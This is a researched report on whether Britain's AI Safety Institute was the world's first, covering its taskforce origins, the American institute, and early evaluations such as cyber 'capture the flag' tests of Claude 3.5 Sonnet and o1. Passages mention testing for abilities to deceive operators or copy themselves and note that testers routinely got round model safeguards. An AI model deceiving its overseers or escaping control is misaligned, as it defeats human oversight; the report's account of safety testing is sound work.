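# Rishi Sunak's claim that Britain founded "the world's first AI Safety Institute"

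## From the taskforce to Sunak's announcement, April to October 2023

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in a speech at the Royal Society in London, "I can announce that we will establish the world's first AI Safety Institute" (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The institute was to be a government body that would test new AI models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The claim to be first is open to dispute because the United States announced an institute of the same name on 1 November, a day before Britain launched its own. Whether Britain was first also depends on what counts as founding an institute, since on 26 October it had a taskforce already working on AI testing but only a plan for the institute that would succeed it.

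### Frontier AI and how to test it

The British government uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition appears in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023). A model therefore stops counting as frontier AI once stronger ones appear. In 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing an international summit on AI safety, told MPs that GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to take between 10 and 100 times that investment.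 Spending more reliably produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict which abilities a new model would have.

This is why there was interest in evaluation, which means systematically testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers can give the model a standard set of questions, such as a bar exam, or let people try to make it misbehave. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023) that researchers at a public event in Las Vegas had sent hundreds of thousands of messages to language models to try to draw out unsafe replies. Testers can also change one detail of a request and compare the answers. The British team did this with social class, and Clifford told MPs that the model gave less ambitious advice when the request contained cues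 that the user was working class.

A model can pass such tests and still be unsafe. Testers find only what they look for, and a user may later fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of data) and bring out abilities that nobody tested. Clifford's rule was that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it, which means testers have to fine-tune it if users can.

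### The taskforce

The British effort to build this skill inside government began with rather different aims. On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data so that one system can serve many purposes. According to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services would follow within six months. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but most of the announcement was about growth, productivity and "sovereign" national capability.

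The government modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Covid-19 vaccines for Britain. It wanted the same speed and delegated authority, with a chair who could make decisions quickly and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth was an entrepreneur who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He had also invested in AI companies, and under the terms in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He later told the Lords that this was "reasonably expensive" for someone taking an unpaid job. The emphasis had by then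 shifted towards safety, and the June announcement made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit, which Britain would host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

The body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Twelve days later, ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's "role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The statement still listed public-sector uses of AI, one of the older aims, among the taskforce's jobs.

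Hogarth announced an advisory board on the day of the renaming. Two of its seven members were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. Three were government security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Clifford, the vice-chair. In the Lords, Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth said that he was eleven weeks into the job and called the issue "a sequencing challenge". He said national security came first because neglecting it could cause great harm, and that other areas were being built up in parallel.

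The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived in June, just one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth repeated this account to the Lords and, a year later, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

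Hogarth measured progress in years of combined research experience. The team had over 50 years by 7 September. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), dated 30 October, the figure was 150, and Hogarth wrote that the team had tripled its capacity in seven weeks.

Neither report gives a headcount, and it isn't clear that the number of researchers tripled. Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September that he had ten people "with real frontier expertise". A ministerial answer from that autumn, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, puts the number of researchers at 14. If the team was still about that size at the end of October, its members averaged more than ten years' experience each, against five in September. A few senior recruits can raise such a figure considerably. At least one member, the research director Yarin Gal, also kept his existing post, at Oxford. Still, there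 was now a working research group where there had been one doctoral student, and it had agreements to work with 11 outside organisations. Hogarth's claim was narrower than Sunak's. He described "the first team inside a G7 government" that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, and said he was still "building" it.

The term "AI Safety Institute" was in use before the speech. The Guardian had seen it in a draft agenda for the summit, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Clifford, who was close to Sunak, played the idea down on 3 October. In a post that DIGIT quoted, he wrote that the summit was not about setting up a new international institution and that most countries would want to develop their own capabilities.

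### The argument of the speech

Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology but spent much of the speech on its dangers. The government had that day published its own analysis of AI risk, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that it could help terrorists and fraudsters, and that in the most unlikely cases humanity might lose control of it completely. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this last risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that a government had a duty to take it seriously because the consequences would be grave and the developers themselves were warning of it.

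Sunak began his case for an institute by stating that "the only people testing the safety of AI" were the organisations developing it. He said these companies did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and were competing to build the best ones fastest. He argued that the state should not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had already used in September, in his first report and before the Lords.

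This overstated the situation in 2023, as the taskforce's own publications show. One of the partners Hogarth had announced in September, ARC Evals, was a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly in-house but with a few external contractors. It would have been more accurate to say that outsiders could test a model before its release only if the company let them.

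Sunak then argued, in a couple of sentences, that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. Donelan (2023) explained a week later, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee, that such tests require very sensitive knowledge and that a private firm running them could face legal consequences. To judge whether a chatbot would really help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know a good deal about making one, and states guard that knowledge. This is the strongest part of Sunak's case, and it explains why the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board. But it doesn't apply to all the work Sunak described for the institute, since a university or a charity can test a model for bias perfectly well.

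Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because his government favoured innovation on principle and partly because he thought it impossible to write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He therefore wanted the state to build its own ability to understand and evaluate models through the institute.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government think tank on the day of the speech, Gill (2023) approved of learning the facts before jumping to solutions. But Gill doubted whether Britain could lead the world to a common position before working out its own, and suspected that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office, was also looking for a legacy.

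Ignorance of a technology is a fair reason to delay rules on how companies must build it, but a much weaker reason to delay a rule that would let the state inspect it. Sunak did not distinguish between these two kinds of rule. Without a rule allowing inspection, government testers depended on the consent of the companies they were supposed to check.

### More money and better access

Sunak supported "world's first" by saying that Britain had put more funding into AI safety than any other country and that it alone had privileged access to the companies' models. He had already made the funding claim and announced the promise of access on 12 June, before the taskforce had a chair, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023).

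The funding claim rested on the £100 million, which Sunak said Britain had "already invested". Most of it must still have been unspent. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told MPs on 8 November that the sum covered that financial year and the next. By mid-September Hogarth had been spending mainly on recruitment and had hired ten frontier researchers. Baroness Harding said that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them".

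It is also doubtful that all of the £100 million was for safety. In April the government had meant it for infrastructure and procurement. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that when the taskforce became the institute, its work on public-sector uses of AI and on strengthening British AI capabilities stayed behind in DSIT. It is unclear how much of the money was for that work.

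Sunak offered no foreign figures for comparison, and neither did Donelan when she repeated the claim on 13 December, in a later session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The claim may still have been true. The French money that Brooks cited to the Lords as an example, €40 million for open-source development and €500 million for work on language models, was for building AI. Even a fraction of £100 million would have been a large budget for testing it.

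Sunak said that the companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". He could point to a commitment made in June by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes, but The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear at the time what they had pledged to share. By late September officials were still negotiating to examine the models' internal workings. The companies were reluctant because they feared exposing proprietary information or attracting cyberattacks, and no law required them to agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), which relayed a Financial Times report.

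Four days after the speech, Hogarth's second report described the taskforce as still working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". On 8 November Clifford told MPs that the agreements with the three companies were "being negotiated". He said the testers were by then getting access in the form the public would have, and had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So on 26 October Britain had a public promise from three leading developers, perhaps some working access, and no completed set of agreements. No other government is known to have had as much, which gives "uniquely" some support, but "already" was premature. How far the companies kept the promise became clear only after the institute opened.

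Sunak was more careful with his tense when he spoke about the institute itself. He said "we will establish" it and, later in the speech, that Britain was "well-placed to create" it. Hogarth's report of 30 October was less careful. It described Sunak as "creating an AI Safety Institute in which our work will continue", but the next sentence called the institute "the first state-backed organisation" for frontier AI safety in the public interest, as though it were already open. The researchers, the budget and everything else that could have justified the present tense still belonged to the taskforce.

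## The American institute and the question of who was first, 1 and 2 November 2023

### Harris and Raimondo, 1 November

When the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, Britain's institute was still a plan. That afternoon Kamala Harris, the US vice president, gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles away. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) had announced her speech on 26 October, the day Sunak gave his. Harris said that she and President Biden "have established the United States AI Safety Institute", according to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023).

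Other American officials used different tenses. In a fact sheet on Harris's visit, the White House wrote that the administration "is establishing" the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) used "will establish". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was at Bletchley Park that day. The prepared text of her speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), announced that the United States "will create its own AI Safety Institute".

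The Americans did not agree about the British institute either. The White House called it "planned", while Raimondo welcomed "the UK's launch" of it the day before it launched. Harris and the fact sheet implied that America already had an institute and Britain was still planning one, while Raimondo implied the opposite. Raimondo is the more reliable source on the American institute, because her department had to set it up.

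The US institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities and run its own evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It would also give regulators technical guidance on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. Its brief emphasised standards more than that of Sunak's institute did. The brief also suited Harris's argument that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from AI-designed biological weapons to a faulty algorithm that removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan.

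Two days earlier Biden had signed an executive order on AI, a presidential directive that binds federal agencies, and the institute was to carry out parts of it. Harris said that under the administration's plans AI developers would have to submit their safety test results to the government. In a report of 1 November, reproduced in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), Politico contrasted this with Britain's approach, which depended on the companies' consent. The United States had already ordered companies to hand over information when it announced its institute, and in that respect it was ahead of Britain.

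### The launch on 2 November

Britain launched its institute the next day. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper the UK government presented to Parliament, states, "As of today, the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute". The government's print file of the paper bears the time 13:00 on 1 November, 43 minutes before Harris began to speak, so the text, including its claims to be first, was probably not an answer to Harris.

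Little changed inside the organisation on the day. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the taskforce's advisory board became the institute's, and its research team became what the UK government called the "initial core" of the new staff. The institute had no chief executive, and the process for appointing one was to begin "shortly". The companies had promised the taskforce access to their models, but that promise needed renewing, and the government wrote that it "will seek" the same for the institute.

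The main change from the taskforce was that the institute would be permanent. The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. It also promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers.

The policy paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

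- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- harm to society, such as biased output and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute would not be a regulator. It would not declare any model "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The government also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

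The UK government's accompanying press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, announced the launch of the "World's first AI Safety Institute" in its subheading. Further down, the government listed the US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore as partners. Raimondo, who had welcomed Britain's "launch" a day early, now welcomed its "announcement to establish" an institute. The release includes friendly statements from five foreign governments, none of which repeated the claim to be first.

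Calling the American partnership "agreed" was fair as a statement of intent. Raimondo had committed her side to a formal partnership the day before, but the two governments did not sign it until 1 April 2024. At the signing ceremony, she described the signing as the culmination of that commitment (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*).

### The quarrel over timing

Some people in Britain thought Harris had detracted from Sunak's summit. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the US "definitely cut across the summit". In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), he called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was leading. *Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI risks* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reported that British executives and lawmakers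 had made similar complaints to Reuters. One complaint was that Harris had invited research groups to a closed meeting at the embassy on the summit's first day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. A source in Britain's technology department said the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

Harris's aides told Politico that one of her aims was to present the American approach as the blueprint for every country, including Britain. Bloomberg reported that her team was pleased with the attention the speech received.

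Sunak took the American announcement well in public. When Harris visited Downing Street on 1 November, he told her that her speech had been "incredibly significant" (Harris, *Remarks by the Vice President*, 2023). On Politico's podcast he rejected the idea that Washington had upstaged him. At his closing press conference he called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said that Britain was "ahead of I think any other country" in developing the capabilities and tools to keep people safe. That claim is about capacity, so it doesn't depend on which country announced its institute first.

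It is less clear whether the Americans were copying him. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described their institute as an imitation of Sunak's move the week before. But a British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed Britain of its plans months earlier, and that the two sides had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. The official was anonymous and had an obvious interest in easing tensions. Still, an American official also spoke of close cooperation on the timing of announcements, and governments usually take longer than six days to plan a new institute inside a federal agency.

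If the British official was right, the Americans did not get the idea from Sunak's speech, and the British government knew when Sunak promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" that a second one was about to appear. Sunak's claim would still be true as a matter of dates, but Britain would have been only just ahead of an ally.

### Four meanings of "first"

The dates give different winners depending on what an institute has to do to count as founded.

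| Meaning of "first" | Britain | United States | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 | Britain, by six days |
| First declared to exist | 2 November 2023 | 1 November 2023, in Harris's speech | United States by a day if Harris's wording counts; otherwise Britain |
| First with a working team | By September 2023, as the taskforce | First director named on 7 February 2024 | Britain, by about five months |
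| First state body of its kind | By September 2023, as the taskforce | 1 November 2023 at the earliest | Britain, if the "kind" is a public body that tests frontier AI for safety |

Britain publicly announced its institute first, whatever Washington had told London in private. Sunak spoke six days before Harris did, a gap short enough for later accounts to miss. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which compares the early institutes, says that both countries announced theirs in November 2023.

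The American case for having declared an institute first rests on one verb in Harris's speech. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because both institutes began as units inside existing departments, and such a unit more or less comes into being when someone with the authority declares it. Harris had that authority, and she declared the American institute a day before the British policy paper took effect.

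American officials, however, went on writing as if the institute did not yet exist. On 5 January 2024, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024), four senators asked for money for an institute that "would be established" within NIST. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* used "will be established" in its opening sentence and "was established" a few lines below. Harris's words do give the United States a lead of one day, but her own government's later statements leave them with little weight as evidence.

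### Staff and money

Britain's lead is much larger if measured by when staff started work. The British researchers had been in post for months by 2 November, although they had all joined the taskforce, not the institute. The US institute got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, on 7 February 2024 (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2024). Kelly was an economic policy adviser at the White House who had helped write Biden's executive order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on AI risk, became chief technology officer.

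In April, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced five more leaders for the institute in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One was Paul Christiano, whom Hogarth had put on the taskforce's advisory board the previous September. As head of AI safety at the US institute, Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangers to national security.

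Money also came slowly. The senators had asked for $10 million, partly so that NIST could hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what models can do. In March 2024 Congress allowed "up to $10 million", according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024) explained that NIST would take this money out of its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. Even if much of the British taskforce's £100 million was for other purposes, Britain probably had several times as much to spend.

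In June 2024 the US institute was still preparing to test models itself. Kelly's presentation that month, published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), included under "Our plan" the aim to "establish a new government capability to directly test frontier models".

An American could fairly object that this comparison counts the taskforce's staff for Britain but not NIST's for the United States, even though NIST had people working on AI well before Harris spoke. NIST also moved quickly. On 2 November NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and charities to join a consortium that would help the institute develop its methods. It set a deadline of 2 December for letters of interest and planned a workshop for 17 November. By June 2024 the consortium had more than 280 members.

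But the two groups did different work. The taskforce had hired its researchers to evaluate frontier models, and they continued to do so after 2 November. NIST's existing staff mostly produced frameworks and guidance for other organisations to use, and Kelly called direct testing "new". Britain therefore had a working team first. Its lead was about five months if measured from September to Kelly's appointment, and longer if measured to the start of American testing.

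### Earlier public bodies

Private organisations had worked on AI safety long before 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dates from 2000, and ARC Evals, which Christiano had started and which later became METR, had already tested frontier models for their developers. Sunak again did not mention such groups in a UK government statement of 2 November, but in its policy paper the government acknowledged that "a small number of private organisations" evaluated the most advanced systems. It said that most of these evaluations took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. It claimed only that the institute was the first "state-backed" organisation of its kind, and the claim would be false without that qualification.

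Several other public bodies already dealt with AI when Britain founded its institute. In August 2023, two months before Sunak's speech, Spain's government approved the statute of a national agency for supervising AI. The agency's purpose is to make companies and public bodies obey the law, above all the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation at the time. The agency is a regulator, and the British institute was expressly not one.

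Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. The foundation develops an open-source toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Its work is closer to that of the British institute because it involves testing, but the companies do the testing themselves. Singapore's minister for communications, Josephine Teo, described frontier AI as a separate task still ahead. In the British press release of 2 November, she agreed that governments "should develop capabilities" to test frontier systems and said the authority would work with Britain to build them.

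NIST is the strongest rival. It is a technical government agency without regulatory powers over AI. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that design or use AI, and it added an online resource centre in March and a public working group on generative AI in June. If "AI safety" means reducing harm from AI in general, NIST was doing it before the taskforce existed, and Britain was not first. Britain was ahead of NIST only if the term means testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

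Britain's institute would be the first under the definition used by Araujo and colleagues, who describe the first wave of safety institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. This excludes Spain's agency, which has regulatory powers, and the AI Verify Foundation and NIST's earlier AI work, whose mandates were too general. But they drew these criteria from the British, American and Japanese institutes. A definition based partly on the British institute will fit it better than it fits older bodies, so it can clarify what Britain was first to create, but not whether that is the right basis for deciding who was first.

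In its policy paper, the British government called the institute "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". About a page later, it described the taskforce as the first state body "dedicated to the safety of advanced AI". Both statements can be true only if the taskforce and the institute are the same body.

The government described the institute both as "an evolution" of the taskforce and as "a new institution". If they were two bodies, the taskforce, not the institute, was the first state body for advanced AI safety. If they were one body, it had been at work for months before Harris spoke, so she did not have a one-day lead. But in that case, Sunak's announcement on 26 October was that a body Britain already had would be renamed and kept going for longer.

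The chair, the board, the researchers and the safety work all carried over, so it is more natural to treat the taskforce and the institute as one continuous body. Later catalogues tend to agree. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates the British institute from the taskforce's announcement in April 2023 and Hogarth's appointment that June, and the American one from February 2024. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a database entry about the British institute under its present name, calls it "the first government-backed AI safety body in the world". But April is too early a starting point, because ministers then wanted the taskforce mainly to build and adopt AI. By September it had a team of researchers for evaluating frontier models, and no other government is known to have had one then.

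## The institute's first fifteen months, November 2023 to February 2025

Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, that there was "no playbook" for such a body when Britain launched its institute. By then Ilott was the institute's director and Leung its chief technology officer. They had inherited a research team and a large budget, but no legal powers.

### An office inside a ministry

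The institute was part of DSIT, and its three jobs of evaluation, research and information sharing all depended on voluntary cooperation. Evaluation and research required access to private companies' models. Competition law and trade secrets limited what rival developers could tell one another, and the UK government hoped they would confide in the institute as a trusted intermediary.

Some of the research was meant to improve the evaluations. The government's list of problems included evaluators underestimating what models can do. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. This uncertainty is a good reason for the institute's refusal to call any model safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".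 Ilott and Leung considered developers ultimately responsible for the safety of their models.

The institute didn't give its four areas of testing equal weight. Ilott and Leung wrote that it focused on "the gravest of risks". Its first published results, in May 2024, came from tests of cyber-attack skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report. Bias, one of Sunak's examples of what the institute would test for, was not among them.

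### Three ways to test a model

By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models, using three methods. In the quickest, software gives a model hundreds of questions, and a second model often grades the answers. This test is easy to repeat for each new model, but a model may correctly answer many questions about viruses without being useful to someone in a laboratory.

Expert probing takes longer than running a fixed list of questions, but it lets a specialist in a particular threat work through a realistic scenario with the model and follow up promising answers.

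The third method is the human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial. Researchers recruit people who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and measure whether AI helps them complete potentially harmful tasks. In a hypothetical study where 30% of the people with AI finished a task and 20% of the people without it did, the uplift would be ten percentage points. Only this method directly measures whether the AI makes a difference, since a model can give correct instructions that a novice can't follow or could have found with a search engine.

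The institute wrote software called Inspect to run its evaluations, and in May 2024 it released the code for anyone to use. Other governments and some leading developers adopted it. In November the institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and published their results on 19 November. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyber-attacks, software development and safeguards. The two teams ran separate tests and helped each other interpret the findings, but the British team did not share its biology results.

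To test the model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, the institute used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice computer system. Fifteen were public, and the institute knew how human competitors had done on them. It had the other 32 developed privately, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training.

The model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The testers' program sent it the task and a list of tools, and the model proposed an action. The program carried out the action in a sealed-off environment and sent back the result. This cycle repeated until the model found the flag or ran out of steps. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

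Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has worked in security for one to three years and a "practitioner" for three to ten.

| Level of challenge | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert (29 challenges) | 90% | 82% | 52% |
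| Apprentice (14 challenges) | 36% | 29% | 0% |

All the models failed three challenges at practitioner level or above.

These percentages are imprecise because there were only 14 apprentice challenges, so the gap between 36% and 29% is a single challenge. The US institute ran a different set of 40 public challenges, on which the upgraded model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference smaller than the measurement error. The tests are therefore evidence that the new Claude was a good deal better at hacking than GPT-4o on the British challenges, but they provide little evidence of whether it was better than its predecessor.

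The British team also had experts test how much human help the model would have needed to complete some of the challenges it had failed. In one of the hardest, the model reliably found two of the target's three weaknesses but could not complete the central step, which involved cryptography, even with hints. In another, it failed even though the tester had supplied the right strategy and part of the code. Such tests are useful because a model that needs one small hint is more dangerous than one that fails even when given the answer, yet both get the same automated score.

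In the British tests, the upgraded model scored 66% on software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the best comparison model. On general reasoning, the scores were 47% and 35%. Both institutes could routinely get round the safeguards in the version they tested. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other models.

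The testers warned that the results might understate what the model could do, because they had limited time with it and spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost.

In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. On the American challenges o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British apprentice challenges it matched the best comparison model at 46%. The institutes had tested an early version that had trouble using the tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Clifford had told MPs that governments should test a model in the form the public will get, but that isn't always possible before release.

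### Sunak's promise of access

The institute could run these tests because Anthropic and OpenAI allowed it to. Sunak had led people to expect a firmer arrangement. At the close of the Bletchley summit, he announced a "historic agreement" that governments and companies would test models together before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The same day, UKTN (2023), a technology news site, noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

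The testing agreement set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) was voluntary and vague. The governments and companies at the session "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. No company committed to handing over a particular model, or to delaying a release until the institute had finished testing it. The governments also described their role as seeing that models "developed within their countries" were tested, and most of the leading developers were American.

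The government and the companies had disagreed over access since the summer of 2023. TIME reported that the government had asked the companies for their model weights and dropped the request when they firmly resisted. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. TIME's report is hard to reconcile with Clifford's statement to MPs in November 2023 that the testers had not asked for weights, unless he meant only the talks then under way.

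Under the eventual compromise, the testers would connect to models on the companies' own servers, and the companies would keep no logs of the tests. Some researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They asked about harmless substitutes instead, reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. Keeping secrets out of the tests slightly weakens Sunak's argument that only governments could do such work, although someone still had to know which harmless tasks resembled the dangerous ones.

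In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had yet to do so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the report a month later. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed some of the companies' replies in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without letting the institute test it first. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. Other people at the companies feared that testing would leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

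The Center concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers of the newsletter objected that the companies might never have made a definite commitment. The wording agreed at Bletchley supports that objection and gives some support to Meta's reply. But it doesn't justify Sunak's statement to the public that the matter was settled.

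MPs continued to press the government on this. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said that the summit had produced an agreement "that developers would submit new models" (Wired-Gov, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). The committee's report of 28 May referred more cautiously to a "reported agreement". The committee asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release and those it had failed to get, and to name any developer that had refused. In April, Donelan had already declined in the Commons to identify the models. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested all the promised models but got no response (*Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

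In the May 2024 progress report, Hogarth wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested it before release, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

Access improved over the following months. In June Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested a nearly final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quoted the disclosure and suspected that the testers had only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed the joint test of the upgraded version, and the test of o1 followed.

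In January 2025 TIME reported that the institute had tested "at least three" frontier models before launch, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These were the three developers that had promised Sunak access in June 2023, so each kept the promise at least once, though Anthropic and OpenAI took about a year or more to do so. It is unknown whether the tests made any model safer, because the institute often did not publish its results or what the companies did in response.

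### The plan for a law

Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to "preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The institute needed the goodwill of the companies it inspected, which gave it a reason to be gentle with them.

The Labour Party, which defeated Sunak's Conservatives in summer 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By November its government also planned to give the institute a legal basis in an Act of Parliament. Ilott and Leung called this a critical step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed.

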